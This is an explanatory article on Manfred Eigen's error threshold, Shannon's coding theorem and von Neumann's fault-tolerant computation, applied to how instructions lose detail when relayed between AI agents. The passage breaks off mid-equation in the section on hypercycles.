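# Eigen's error threshold and the length of instructions that survive copying

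## Copying errors, selection and message length

The error threshold is one answer to the question of how long an instruction can be and still survive when molecules, people or machines copy it again and again, with small errors each time. In *Selforganization of Matter and the Evolution of Biological Macromolecules* (1971), the physical chemist Manfred Eigen set out to explain how chemistry could have got from random molecules to living cells. He found that natural selection can preserve a molecular message only up to a maximum length, which depends mostly on how accurately each part of the message is copied. Written instructions that pass from one AI agent to the next raise a similar question, though it is not obvious that the same answer applies to them. Eigen's limit requires both copying errors and selection, and errors without selection behave rather differently.

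A symbol is the smallest unit copied, such as a nucleotide in RA or DNA (one of four chemical letters), a bit in a computer file, or a single requirement in a set of instructions, such as a spending limit. The length of a message, L, is the number of symbols that must all be right for the message to count as intact. A three-page brief with twelve requirements therefore has a length of twelve, regardless of padding. Per-symbol fidelity, q, is the probability that a symbol is copied correctly in one round of copying, and the per-symbol error rate, ε, is 1 − q. Copy accuracy, Q, is the probability that the whole message is copied without error in one round.

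If errors strike each symbol independently, Q follows from q and L by multiplication. *Extended error threshold mechanism in quasispecies theory via population dynamics* (2024) starts with the smallest interesting case, an organism whose information fills just two places. At an error rate of 0.1, both symbols come out right with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Exactly one comes out wrong with probability 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18, because it could be either of them, and both come out wrong with probability 0.01. A third symbol would multiply the chance of a perfect copy by another 0.9, and so would every symbol after it. In general, then:

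Q = q^L

With five symbols and the same error rate, the chance of a perfect copy is 0.59. With 100 symbols it is about 0.00003.

Eigen plotted the distribution of errors in copies of a 100-symbol message at three levels of fidelity per symbol, q. At q = 0.999, a copy contains 0.1 errors on average, and 90.5 percent of copies are perfect. At q = 0.99, the average is one error, and 37 percent are perfect. At q = 0.9, the average is ten errors, and almost no copies are perfect. For small error rates, the probability of a perfect copy, Q, is very close to e^(−Lε), where e is about 2.718, so it depends almost entirely on the average number of errors per copy, L × ε. A message of 1,000 symbols, copied at an error rate of one in a thousand, therefore has roughly a 37 percent chance of being copied perfectly.

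In the middle case, where q = 0.99, 63 percent of the copies contain at least one error, but the original is still by far the most common single version because the errors differ from copy to copy. A message of 100 nucleotides has 300 possible copies with exactly one wrong letter (100 places, three wrong letters for each), and any particular one of them turns up with a probability of only 0.0012. Chance repairs are rare by the same arithmetic, because a second error would have to hit the damaged place and restore the right letter.

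The assumption that copying errors are independent is convenient but often false. Eigen pointed out that neighbouring nucleotides usually influence how accurately a given nucleotide pairs. The effect could be much stronger in written instructions, since someone summarising a brief may drop a whole paragraph containing six requirements. When errors cluster, the same average error rate leaves more copies intact because the errors are concentrated in fewer of them. For a message of 1,000 symbols with ε = 0.001, the probability of an error-free copy is 0.37 if errors are independent, but 0.999 if any error always affects all the symbols at once.

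### A single line of copies

If each copy serves as the original for the next, the message has to survive every copying, so the chance that it is still intact after n copyings is Q^n, or q^(Ln). For 100 symbols at ε = 0.001, that chance is 0.905 after one copying, 0.37 after ten and under 0.01 after fifty. Only the product of length and number of copyings matters, so ten copyings of a 100-symbol message carry the same risk of error as one copying of a 1,000-symbol message.

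In this formula, each extra symbol lowers the chance of survival by the same small proportion, whether it is the tenth symbol or the thousandth, so there is no length at which the chance drops sharply. No length is safe either, because even a message of one symbol will eventually go wrong if the copying continues. A maximum length exists only once someone chooses an acceptable chance of survival. At this error rate, requiring a 90 percent chance of an intact message after ten copyings allows a length of ten symbols, while requiring 50 percent allows 69.

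How bad the decay looks also depends on what one measures. The chance that the whole message is intact falls with length. The expected share of symbols that are still correct does not depend on length at all when errors are independent, because each symbol runs its own risk regardless of how many others travel with it. After n copyings that share is q^n, leaving aside the rare lucky repairs. The two measures drift apart quickly, as these figures for ε = 0.001 show:

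| Copyings | Chance intact, L = 10 | Chance intact, L = 100 | Chance intact, L = 1,000 | Expected share of symbols correct, any L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.990 | 0.905 | 0.37 | 0.999 |
| 10 | 0.905 | 0.37 | 0.00005 | 0.990 |
| 50 | 0.61 | 0.007 | 2 × 10^−22 | 0.951 |

After fifty copyings, a 100-symbol message has on average 95 symbols right and less than a one percent chance of having all of them right. Which number matters depends on the instruction. A travel brief that has lost five of its hundred details will probably still produce a decent holiday, but a brief for moving a company's database may be worse than useless if one of the five missing details was the order to leave the live copy alone. The same chain can therefore score well in an experiment that measures the percentage of facts retained and badly in one that measures finished jobs. A finding of "95 percent retained" cannot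 by itself support any claim about a maximum length.

(Over very long runs the lucky repairs do start to count. If every wrong letter is equally likely, the share of correct nucleotides levels off at a quarter, which is what random letters would score.)

### What selection adds

Nothing in a line of copies favours the right message over a wrong one. Eigen used a dice game to show how selection changes this. The player has a twenty-sided die, with one face for each of the amino acids in proteins, and tries to reach a specified sequence of 100 by throwing for each position in turn, over and over. There are about 10^130 possible sequences, so without any further rule the game would practically never end. Eigen then added the rule that correct positions are kept. About five positions will be right by chance at the start, and the other 95 need twenty throws each on average, so the player finishes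 after about 1,900 throws.

This is an extreme and rather lenient form of selection, because the rule checks every position separately and keeps every gain. Eigen was clear that selection in nature is harder, since the advantage of one symbol depends on the other symbols. Selection among molecules cannot act on each position separately. It occurs because there are many copies of a message, some versions reproduce faster than others, and there is not room for all of them.

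In a large population of messages, suppose each intact message leaves two copies per round and each damaged message leaves one. After each round the parents disappear, and random losses keep the total constant. If the messages are 100 symbols long, again with ε = 0.001, each copy of an intact message has a 0.905 probability of being perfect. Before the random losses, an intact message therefore leaves 1.81 intact successors on average, while a damaged message leaves one damaged successor. Intact messages become more common whenever they are rare, but they never make up the whole population, because nearly a tenth of their copies contain errors. The population settles at about 81 percent intact and remains near that level even after fifty thousand rounds. A single line of copies with the same message length and error rate has less than a one percent chance of being intact after fifty rounds.

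At 1,000 symbols, the outcome reverses. Intact messages still reproduce twice as fast as damaged ones, but only 37 percent of their copies are perfect. Each therefore leaves an average of 0.74 intact successors, while a damaged message leaves one successor. The intact messages' share of the population shrinks every round until practically none remain.

Eigen's formula gives a threshold between these two lengths. Copy accuracy declines smoothly with length, as it does in a single line, but selection makes the long-run result change abruptly at the threshold. Up to that length, reproduction replaces correct copies as fast as errors destroy them, but beyond it, reproduction only postpones their disappearance.

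The master sequence is the version of the message that reproduces best. Copying errors constantly produce mutants around it, which Eigen compared to a comet's tail, and the stable cloud of master and mutants together is called a quasispecies. *Viral quasispecies* defines the error threshold as the highest mutation rate at which the master sequence can still stabilise the cloud. Above that rate, the master loses its dominance and the population drifts among the possible sequences. The threshold sets a maximum error rate for a given length, or equivalently a maximum length for a given error rate.

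The error threshold does not require special chemistry. *Natural selection. III. Selection versus transmission and the levels of selection* (2011) treats the quasispecies and its threshold as equivalent to the variation that persists when mutation and selection balance each other, which evolutionary biologists already knew about. So the idea may well carry over to other things that get copied, provided that the correct version reproduces faster. The example above also makes the strong assumption that one error slows a message's reproduction as much as fifty errors do. Other ways of assigning reproduction rates do not all produce a sharp threshold.

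Large numbers alone are no substitute for selection. Suppose every message leaves two copies, intact or not. The population doubles each round, and at 100 symbols the number of intact messages grows too, but their expected share falls to 0.905, then 0.82, and so on down the same curve as in a single line. A thousand people who forward a rumour to two friends each do not make it more accurate. (Comparing several copies with each other can recover lost symbols, but that is redundancy, a separate remedy.)

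Eigen complained that information theory always needs "somebody" to define beforehand what is information and what is nonsense. Nobody could do this before there was life. In his account, selection makes the distinction instead, and a sequence has value because it outreproduces the others. By contrast, the correct version of a written instruction is known from the start, at least to its author, but nothing makes that version multiply.

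### Instructions passed between AI agents

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks with tools such as a web browser or a code editor, and many agents can now delegate work to other agents. A person, the principal, gives a manager agent a specification, which is the full set of goals, details and prohibitions the principal wants followed. The manager briefs a subagent, which may brief others. *Faithful, Not Corrective* (2026) calls this chain a relay, and each handoff a hop, if each agent sees only the previous agent's message and has to write the whole handoff anew. Claude Code, a programming tool from the AI company Anthropic, comes close to this arrangement. According to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, a subagent normally starts without the earlier conversation and works from the delegating agent's summary of the task, and by default subagents can nest up to three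 layers deep. Anthropic warns developers that one prompt can grow into a whole tree of agents, but each path from top to bottom is a single line of copies, and a faithful brief gets no more descendants than a garbled one. Rewriting from the last message seems to cause much of the damage. In experiments with chains of agents that left notes for their successors, *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) attributes most of the loss to each note drawing on the one before it. Claude Code has two ways to avoid the relay. Most subagents load a shared file of project instructions directly, and an agent can start a "fork", a subagent that inherits the entire conversation instead of a summary.

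## Redundancy and voting against noise, 1948–1956

Two decades before Eigen's paper, engineers knew that noise need not limit the length of a message if someone along the way can correct the errors. The sender adds extra symbols, and the receiver uses them to work out what the damaged ones were. This takes surprisingly few extra symbols, but they only help a copier that can use them.

### Shannon's coding theorem

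In *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948), the engineer and mathematician Claude Shannon considered a channel that carries 1,000 binary symbols per second and flips one in a hundred of them on average (a 0 arrives as a 1, or a 1 as a 0). He calculated that this channel transmits 919 bits of information per second. The other 81 bits are the information the receiver would need each second to locate the errors. Shannon rejected the figure of 990, which subtracts only the ten symbols expected to be wrong, because the receiver does not know which ones they are. The same subtraction would give 500 bits per second for a channel that flips half its symbols, even though the receiver could do equally well by tossing a coin.

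For a binary channel that flips each symbol independently with probability ε, the capacity in bits per symbol is

C = 1 − H(ε), where H(ε) = −ε log₂ ε − (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε)

H(ε) measures how uncertain the receiver remains about each symbol. It is 0 if the channel makes no errors and 1 if ε is one half. Shannon proved that a sender can make errors as rare as desired at any transmission rate below the capacity C, and that no method can do this at a rate above C. At ε = 0.001, C is 0.989, so about 12 extra symbols per 1,000 are enough in principle for very long messages.

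Repeating a message reduces errors, but bringing them close to zero this way takes more and more copies. Shannon showed that a code can make transmission nearly perfect without such repetition by spreading the protection over a long block. He gave an example that he credited to Richard Hamming. In each block of seven symbols, four carry the message and three are checks, each set so that its own group of four symbols contains an even number of ones. If one symbol flips, the pattern of failed checks identifies it, so the receiver can correct it. The code sends 1.75 symbols per message symbol, compared with three for triple repetition.

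The theorem assumes that sender and receiver agree in advance on a list of permitted signals, spaced so that noise will rarely turn one into something that looks more like another. The receiver compares what arrives with the list and picks the most probable original. Both must know roughly how the noise behaves, wait for a whole block, and encode and decode without mistakes. Shannon proved that at least one good code must exist by showing that codes chosen at random are good on average, but his proof did not supply a practical code.

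Ordinary language already has some redundancy. Shannon noted that a reader can often reconstruct English from context even when a sizable fraction of the letters are wrong. But this redundancy protects spelling better than content. A reader can easily correct "spendnig limit", but if a limit of 500 is miscopied as 5,000, the sentence is still valid English and the reader may not notice the error.

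### Chains of noisy channels

Now put many noisy channels in a row, with a station between each channel and the next. If the stations simply pass on what they receive, a binary symbol ends up wrong whenever an odd number of hops have flipped it. Each hop multiplies the amount by which its chance of being right exceeds one half by 1 − 2ε, so after n hops the probability of error is

(1 − (1 − 2ε)^n) / 2

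At ε = 0.001, the probability that a symbol is wrong is 9 percent after 100 hops and 43 percent after 1,000, and it approaches 50 percent as the chain grows. The capacity of the whole chain falls from 0.989 bits per symbol after one hop to 0.56 after 100 and 0.013 after 1,000. The mathematician John von Neumann derived the same decay for a memory element that sometimes misfires in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (1952). He stressed that the danger is irrelevance more than falsehood, because the stored symbol eventually has no connection with the original.

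No later station can undo this. Let U be the original message, X what one station receives, and Y anything that later stations make from X alone. The data processing inequality states that

I(U;Y) ≤ I(U;X)

where I, the mutual information, is the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about the other. In the words of *Generalization Bounds for Noisy Iterative Algorithms Using Properties of Additive Noise Channels* (2021), "no post-processing of X can increase the information about U". The reason is fairly simple. The earlier station could produce Y from X itself, so it could already learn anything about U that Y reveals. When the processing includes real noise, the loss is strict, as *Strong data-processing inequalities for channels and Bayesian networks* (2015) explains. A binary channel passes on at most a fraction (1 − 2ε)² of the information that enters it, which is 99.6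 percent at ε = 0.001.

A later station can still guess missing details. An agent that receives a holiday brief without its budget may fill in a plausible figure, but that figure comes from general knowledge about holidays and would be the same whatever the principal had written. To recover the actual budget, the agent needs another source, such as a second copy or the original brief. The inequality allows this because Y then no longer depends on X alone.

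Error correction is compatible with the inequality because it acts before the information is lost. A coded block with one or two flipped symbols still determines the message. If each station decodes the block and encodes it again, it sends out a clean one, and the errors from successive hops do not add up. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Capacity Scalability of Line Networks with Batched Codes*, proved that with a fixed block length the achievable rate falls exponentially as hops are added, unless the channel can send some symbols with no risk of confusion. They credit Niesen, Fragouli and Tuninetti with showing that any rate below the capacity of a single channel remains achievable if block length grows as the logarithm of the number of hops. Doubling the number of hops then adds a constant amount to the length of each block.

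The delay is manageable too. *Simple Coding Techniques for Many-Hop Relaying* (2021) considers a single bit travelling down a chain of stations, each of which sends one symbol per time step based only on what it has received so far. According to *Information Velocity of Cascaded Gaussian Channels with Feedback* (2023), Rajagopalan and Schulman had shown that a fixed number of bits can cross such a chain reliably in time proportional to the number of hops.

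### Voting after every hop

Suppose a message of 1,000 binary symbols has to survive 100 hops at ε = 0.001. Without redundancy, all 100,000 symbol copyings must succeed, and the chance of that is about e^−100. (Counting symbols that a second error happens to flip back raises it to e^−95, which is no more useful.)

Now suppose the sender transmits three copies of each symbol. After every hop, the station takes the majority of the three and sends out three fresh copies of the winner. A vote goes wrong only if at least two of the three copies flip, which has probability 3ε² − 2ε³, or about three in a million. Over 100,000 votes the expected number of errors is 0.3, so the message arrives intact with probability e^−0.3, or 0.74. With five copies, at least three have to flip in the same vote, which has a probability of about 10ε³, or one in a hundred million. The message then survives with probability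 0.999.

| Method | Symbols sent per message symbol | Chance that the message arrives intact |
|---|---|---|
| No redundancy | 1 | less than 10^−41 |
| Three copies, one vote at the very end | 3 | 6 × 10^−11 |
| Hamming's code, corrected after every hop | 1.75 | 0.59 |
| Three copies, vote after every hop | 3 | 0.74 |
| Five copies, vote after every hop | 5 | 0.999 |

The timing of the correction matters greatly. Three copies are nearly useless if they are compared only at the end, when each has a 9 percent chance of being wrong. Reaching 0.999 with a single final vote would take 21 copies of each symbol instead of five.

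Each further pair of copies makes a wrong vote roughly 300 times rarer, so the number of copies needed grows only with the logarithm of L × n. Seven copies would carry the same message over 10,000 hops with better than 0.999 reliability. For any fixed number of copies, however, the message still decays as it does in a single line of copies, but with a much smaller ε. Triple voting cuts an error rate from one in a thousand to three in a million, and after about 231 hops the message has an even chance of containing an error.

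The arithmetic assumes binary symbols, which is if anything pessimistic. With more possible values, two damaged copies will often disagree with each other, which at least alerts the station to an error. The more worrying assumption is that errors in different copies are independent. Suppose one error in a hundred strikes all copies of a symbol in the same way, perhaps because the station misread its input before copying it. Over 100,000 copyings, that makes one shared error on average, and adding copies then cannot raise the chance of survival above 0.37. Shared misreadings are easy to imagine in written instructions, and they are an obvious worry for any vote among similar AI agents.

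### When the voter also makes mistakes

So far the votes themselves have been free of error. Von Neumann, whose lectures appeared in print in 1956, dropped this assumption. He wanted to know whether a machine could work reliably if every one of its parts, including those that correct errors, sometimes misfired. Let ε now be the probability that a component misfires, and let a voting component receive three independent signals that ought to agree, each wrong with probability η. Its output is then wrong with probability

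η′ = ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³)

The result of each vote can be fed into further votes of the same kind. If each component fails with probability ε below one sixth, repeated voting settles at an error level slightly above ε, or about 10 percent for components that fail 8 percent of the time. The output can never be more reliable than the last component. If ε is one sixth or more, the error level climbs to one half however small it was at the start, and the machine's output no longer depends on its input.

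This is a true threshold, and it arises without selection. It applies to the components' error rate and sets no maximum length for a message. Below it, a designer can protect a longer computation by adding more parts.

The number of parts was a serious problem in von Neumann's first design. Every vote needs three independent inputs, so each additional step in a computation roughly triples the number of components. A calculation with 160 consecutive steps would need about 2 × 10^76 components, which he estimated was somewhat more than the number of electrons in the universe. The design also had to handle operations whose inputs can differ without any error, where voting cannot help. This requirement lowered the tolerable failure rate from one sixth to 0.73 percent, though he noted that voting more often at each step could raise this limit.

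His second design replaced every wire with a bundle of wires. A bundle means "yes" if at least 93 percent of its wires fire and "no" if at most 7 percent do. Anything in between counts as a malfunction. Each operation blurs the signal a little, so a restoring stage then shuffles and recombines the wires to push the share firing back towards 0 or 100 percent. Larger bundles can bring the risk of malfunction down towards zero only if components fail less than 1.07 percent of the time. At a failure rate of 0.5 percent, an operation malfunctions about 3 percent of the time with bundles of 1,000 wires, and only a few times in ten billion with bundles of 10,000.

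Von Neumann estimated that a computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes would need bundles of about 14,000 wires to run for eight hours between errors, and he judged this impractical with the technology of his day. The neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch recalled in *Reliable Systems Using Unreliable Units* that von Neumann was unhappy with the result, because it required better neurons than he could expect in real brains. This scheme, too, relied on errors being independent. The shuffling was meant to stop them from travelling together, but von Neumann conceded that a constant failure rate, unaffected by earlier inputs, was unrealistic.

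Stored information needs protection from noise, just as transmitted information does. *Reliable Computation in Computing Systems Designed from Unreliable Components* (1968) builds on a proof that memories made entirely of unreliable parts can hold information reliably. Gács (1986) wrote that information stored anywhere during a computation with such parts decays and "must be actively maintained".

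*Reliable Remote Inference from Unreliable Components* (Liu, Ma and Tafazolli, 2026) extends this work to several unreliable stages in series. It models a receiver that can store m error-prone bits per task, each with capacity C. If the work passes through K stages and each stage sees only the stored output of the one before, the stages have to share the m bits. At most (m/K) × C bits of useful information can then reach the end, so the limit for ten stages is a tenth of the limit for one. The extra loss disappears from the bound if later stages can still consult the raw input. The paper is about faulty hardware, such as processors exposed to radiation in orbit, so its figures do not carry over to AI agents. However, the arrangement that causes the extra loss is very close to a relay of agents.

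All of these methods need a copier that can apply the code. It must be able to identify which three symbols stand for the same original, which checks belong to which block, or which signals are on the agreed list. A replicating RNA molecule has no mechanism for this. Copying pairs one nucleotide after another, and a damaged sequence can serve as a template just as an intact one can. Some enzymes proofread, which raises q by removing letters that do not match the template, but they preserve any error already in the template.

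## Eigen's derivation of a maximum length, 1971–1979

In his 1971 paper, Eigen asked how the first replicating molecules could have kept any information without error-correcting codes or enzymes to check their copies. In a living cell, proteins copy the nucleic acids, and the nucleic acids carry the instructions for the proteins, so neither seems able to come first. Eigen compared this arrangement to a closed loop, which must have been started somewhere, though the starting point no longer matters once the loop closes.

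Eigen's dice game showed that chance alone could not have supplied the first long instructions. In *Stages of Emerging Life* (1982), Eigen and Peter Schuster, a theoretical chemist in Vienna and his main collaborator on the theory, put the length of a gene for one of the smallest proteins at about 300 nucleotides. Useful sequences must therefore have started short and grown by selection, and each improvement had to survive copying until the next one arose.

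Eigen pictured a box with permeable walls. Energy-rich building blocks flow in, the molecules inside serve as templates for new copies, and spent material flows out. An adjustable outflow also removes whole molecules to keep their total number constant, so a sequence can become more numerous only at the expense of the others. Without that outflow, every sequence that formed faster than it broke down would keep increasing in number. Eigen did not suppose that any pond on the early Earth met these conditions exactly. He compared them to the ideal cycle that physicists use to analyse steam engines, which no real engine has ever followed.

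### The rate equations

Suppose the box contains many different sequences, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. In slightly simplified notation, Eigen's equation for sequence i is

dx_i/dt = (A_i Q_i − D_i − Ē) x_i + Σ w_ij x_j

- x_i is the share of the population that has sequence i, and dx_i/dt is the rate at which that share changes.
- A_i is the number of copies, good or bad, that one molecule of sequence i yields per unit of time.
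- Q_i is the fraction of those copies without any error.
- D_i is the rate at which molecules of sequence i break down.
- w_ij is the rate at which miscopying of another sequence j happens to produce sequence i. The sum covers all the other sequences.
- Ē is the average of A − D over the whole population, or its mean net production. The outflow has to remove molecules at this rate to keep the total constant.

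Leaving the last sum aside, a sequence spreads if its accurate copies, minus its losses, exceed the population's mean net production. That mean rises as better sequences spread, so a sequence that is spreading can later decline. Eigen and Schuster illustrated this with five sequences that begin with equal shares and copy without error. Their net production ranges from 0.3 to 1.01, and the mean starts at about 0.75. The slowest sequence disappears first, then the next slowest, until only the fastest remains and the mean has reached 1.01. A new mutant with a net production of 1.2 then displaces that sequence in the same way.

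When copying is imperfect, one mixture of sequences, called the quasispecies, outgrows all the others while keeping its proportions constant. A change of variables makes the equations linear, so standard algebra can solve them. The quasispecies is the dominant eigenvector of this linear system.

For a sequence of 300 nucleotides, the full system has about 4 × 10^180 equations, one for each possible sequence. Eigen obtained a usable formula by simplifying it:

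- All the competitors of the master sequence reproduce at the same rate, however many errors they contain.
- No mutant ever turns back into the master through a lucky second error.
- The population is so large that chance plays no part.

Eigen knew that chance could matter, since every new mutant begins as a single molecule and may be lost before it multiplies. He treated chance in a separate part of the paper. Schuster, in *Evolution on “realistic” fitness landscapes*, lists the first two simplifications as the basis of the original threshold. The assumption of equal competitors became the most contentious. Altenberg (2019), in *How Much Information Can Natural Selection Maintain?*, considers the sharp threshold an artefact of that assumption.

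### The master's share and the maximum length

Let x now stand for the master's share, which leaves 1 − x for everything else. The master yields copies at rate A, its competitors yield them at the lower rate B, and all molecules break down at rate D. The mean net production is then

Ē = A x + B (1 − x) − D

The master gains accurate copies at rate AQ and loses molecules through breakdown and outflow:

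dx/dt = x (AQ − D − Ē)

Substituting Ē makes D cancel out:

dx/dt = x [AQ − B − (A − B) x]

The share stops changing when the right-hand side is zero. This happens if the master is absent (x = 0) or if the square bracket is zero, which gives x = (AQ − B)/(A − B). The superiority σ is A/B, so dividing top and bottom by B yields the steady share of the master:

x = (σQ − 1)/(σ − 1)

For the earlier example of 100 symbols, where σ is 2 and Q is 0.905, this gives the same 81 percent as before.

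The share is positive only if

σQ > 1

The master leaves σ copies in the time a competitor leaves one, and σQ of those copies are correct. If σQ is above one, the master's share grows from any starting point, however small, until it reaches the steady value. If σQ is below one, the share shrinks towards zero, even if the population starts with only master sequences.

For the maximum length, replace Q with q^L, which assumes that errors are independent. The survival condition σq^L > 1 becomes, after taking logarithms,

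L < ln σ / (−ln q)

For small error rates, −ln q is almost equal to 1 − q, so

L_max = ln σ / (1 − q) = ln σ / ε

In 1971 Eigen expressed the maximum length in terms of the lowest copy accuracy that allows the master sequence to survive, which is 1/σ in later notation.

If breakdown rates differ, σ equals the master's copying rate divided by the sum of its breakdown rate and the mean net production of its competitors. A sequence can therefore gain superiority by lasting longer as well as by copying faster.

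If the master has no advantage, σ is 1 and the maximum length is zero. The rate equation then becomes dx/dt = −A(1 − Q)x, which is the same exponential decay as in a single line of copies.

### Superiority, error rate and length

With σ = 10 and ε = 0.001, the formula gives a maximum of about 2,300 symbols. Raising σ to 100 only doubles this, to about 4,600. Reducing ε to 0.0001 while keeping σ at 10 raises it to about 23,000. At the original error rate, the master would have to reproduce ten billion times as fast as its competitors to reach 23,000 symbols.

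The difference arises because each additional symbol multiplies the chance of a perfect copy by q, whereas the master's superiority, σ, multiplies its output only once per copying. Each doubling of σ therefore raises the maximum length by the same number of symbols, about 693 at ε = 0.001, whether σ goes from 2 to 4 or from 100 to 200. Halving ε doubles the maximum length for any σ.

The condition can also be written as Lε < ln σ, where Lε is the average number of errors per copy. A population with σ = 10 can tolerate up to 2.3 errors per copy on average, and one with σ = 100 can tolerate up to 4.6. Altenberg quotes Eigen and Schuster's 1977 summary, "the limit being inversely proportional to the average error rate per symbol".

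Eigen noted that superiority restricts length strongly only when the reproduction rates are close together, which can easily happen. At ε = 0.001, a master that reproduces 10 percent faster than its competitors can sustain about 95 symbols, and one that reproduces 1 percent faster can sustain only ten. A tenfold advantage is enormous in most competition between living things, so the formula usually permits shorter lengths than its logarithm may suggest.

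The master is already scarce well before the maximum. These are its steady shares of the population at ε = 0.001:

| Length | σ = 2 | σ = 10 | σ = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 81% | 89% | 90% |
| 500 | 21% | 56% | 60% |
| 1,000 | 0 | 30% | 36% |
| 2,000 | 0 | 4% | 13% |
| 2,200 | 0 | 1% | 10% |
| 4,000 | 0 | 0 | 0.8% |
| Maximum length | about 690 | about 2,300 | about 4,600 |

At σ = 10 and 2,000 symbols, 96 percent of the population is defective, yet selection can maintain this state indefinitely. The master remains by far the most common single sequence. If the symbols are nucleotides, the master has 6,000 possible mutants with one error. Each is about 2,700 times rarer than the master, but together they outnumber it by more than two to one.

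The same example can be used to check the assumption that mutants never turn back into the master. At 2,000 symbols, such reversals add less than one part in ten thousand to the master's production. Eigen and Schuster report that approximations of this kind work quite well for chains of more than about 20 symbols. Beyond the threshold, reversals keep the master from disappearing altogether, but it becomes about as rare as any random sequence.

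Early life needed some copying errors, since selection can only work on differences. Eigen thought the best copying accuracy for further evolution was just high enough to preserve the master sequence, which left plenty of mutants that might be improvements. He and Schuster concluded that evolution is fastest near the threshold. If they were right, genomes should be about as long as their copying mechanisms allow.

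### Copying mechanisms and genome sizes

In *A principle of natural self-organization* (1977), Eigen and Schuster compared this expectation with known organisms by matching copying mechanisms to genome sizes. The following table uses their scheme in round figures, with maximum lengths calculated as ln σ/ε.

| Copying mechanism | Error rate ε | L_max at σ = 2 | L_max at σ = 20 | L_max at σ = 200 | Example and its length |
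|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNA without enzymes | 0.05 | 14 | 60 | 106 | Precursor of transfer RNA, 80 |
| RNA with a viral copying enzyme | 0.0005 | 1,400 | 6,000 | 10,600 | The virus Qβ, 4,500 |
| DNA with proofreading | 10^−6 | 0.7 million | 3.0 million | 5.3 million | The bacterium *E. coli*, 4 million |
| DNA in cells with a nucleus | 10^−9 | 0.7 billion | 3.0 billion | 5.3 billion | Humans, 3 billion |

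(Transfer RNAs are short molecules that bring amino acids to the site of protein synthesis.)

The lengths in the last column range from 80 to 3 billion, but the expected number of errors per copy stays between about two and four. The superiority each example would need therefore also falls within a fairly narrow range, from about 9 for Qβ to 55 for the transfer RNA precursor and *E. coli*. This looks like strong evidence that copying accuracy determines how long a genome can become.

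Later measurements did not fit part of the pattern. They put the error rate of *E. coli* at about 5 × 10^−10 per nucleotide, roughly 2,000 times lower than the figure in the table. With 4.6 million nucleotides, the bacterium then makes about one error per 400 copies of its genome, and a master with an advantage of only a quarter of a percent could survive. For human DNA, the later figure is about 0.16 errors per copying, which requires a superiority of only 1.17. Both genomes are far below their maximum length under Eigen's formula. The threshold may therefore have prevented *E. coli* from using a much less accurate enzyme, but it does not explain why the genome has 4.6 million nucleotides rather than 46 million.

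A later estimate for Qβ is 6.5 errors per copy, which would require a superiority of about 665. Either most of its mutants hardly reproduce, the estimate is too high, or the simple model does not fit the virus.

The first row is the one that matters for the origin of life, but its error rate was uncertain. In 1982, Eigen and Schuster estimated it from an experiment in the laboratory of the chemist Leslie Orgel. Orgel's group let RNA letters assemble without enzymes along a template made entirely of cytosine, which pairs with guanine. When they supplied equal amounts of guanine and adenine, they found one wrong adenine for every 200 guanines. This implies q = 0.995, ten times fewer errors than in the table. But guanine and cytosine form the stronger of the two normal RNA pairs, so Eigen and Schuster treated 0.995 as an upper limit. They estimated the maximum length without enzymes at around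 100 nucleotides or somewhat less, about the size of a transfer RNA.

This estimate depends on superiority as well as chemistry. At an error rate of 0.01, a limit of 100 corresponds to σ = 2.7. With σ = 20, the limit would be 300, enough for the small protein gene mentioned above. No one knows how much faster the best molecules reproduced on the early Earth, so the figure of 100 is only a reasonable guess.

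### Proofreading

Eigen concluded that the mechanism for recognising each symbol has to improve as genomes grow. The limited difference in binding energy between right and wrong nucleotides restricts how accurate simple pairing can be. A wrong nucleotide binds to the template more weakly and usually falls off sooner, but some stay long enough to become part of the copy.

Cells get around this limit by testing the same pair more than once. In 1974, the physicist John Hopfield described a general way to do this, known as kinetic proofreading. Suppose one wrong nucleotide in a hundred passes the first test. If the wrong nucleotides that pass get another chance to fall off, and again only one in a hundred stays, the error rate drops to one in ten thousand. The cell has used the same difference in binding energy twice. This works only if nucleotides cannot skip the first test and enter at the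 second. To prevent that, the cell uses energy to drive a step between the two tests that almost never runs backwards.

Many enzymes that copy DNA have a separate site for removing mistakes. If the newest nucleotide fits badly, copying slows down, and the end of the new strand can move to this site, which cuts the nucleotide off. The enzyme then adds another in its place. If the enzyme inserts a wrong nucleotide once in 100,000 attempts, and the site fails to remove one mistake in a hundred, the remaining error rate is one in ten million. The site also removes some correct nucleotides, so greater accuracy takes more time and energy.

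Other enzymes repair mismatches after copying. A mismatch shows that two letters don't pair correctly, but not which of them is wrong. *E. coli* has chemical marks on its DNA that are at first present only on the old strand, so the repair enzymes can replace the letter on the unmarked strand. Without a sign of which strand is the original, they would make the error permanent about half the time.

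In Eigen's formula, catching 99 percent of errors makes the maximum length 100 times greater. Getting the same increase from stronger selection would require raising σ to its hundredth power, for example from 10 to 10^100.

### Eigen's paradox

Proofreading would have helped the first replicators, but the enzymes that do it are proteins with long genes. Without enzymes, a population can maintain a sequence of only about 100 nucleotides, and the gene for even a very small protein needs about 300. A protein gene is also useless without machinery to translate it, which requires more genes. So a genome long enough to encode accurate copying could not be maintained unless copying was already accurate. *Hypercycle* (Szostak, Wasik and Blazewicz, 2016) describes this problem, now known as Eigen's paradox, as a vicious circle.

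RNA molecules can act as catalysts themselves, which would remove the need for translation. The difficulty would then be to find an RNA that copies others well and is still short enough to survive its own error rate.

Dividing the information among several short genes, each below the limit, would not normally preserve all of it. Ten genes of 100 nucleotides contain as many symbols as one gene of 1,000, but they would compete for the same building blocks. Unless they reproduced at exactly the same rate, selection would preserve one and discard the other nine. In Eigen and Schuster's example with five sequences, only the fastest survived. In an interview for Web of Stories, Eigen recalled that his work on the hypercycle grew out of the difficulty of getting enough information together at the beginning.

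### Hypercycles

A hypercycle is a ring of replicating molecules in which each one helps the next to reproduce. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Hypercycles* describes the version with proteins, in which each RNA codes for an enzyme that speeds up the copying of the next RNA, and the last RNA's enzyme speeds up the copying of the first.

In the simplest equations, the growth of member i depends on its own share and on that of the member before it:

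dx_i/dt = x_i (k_i x_(i−1) − φ)

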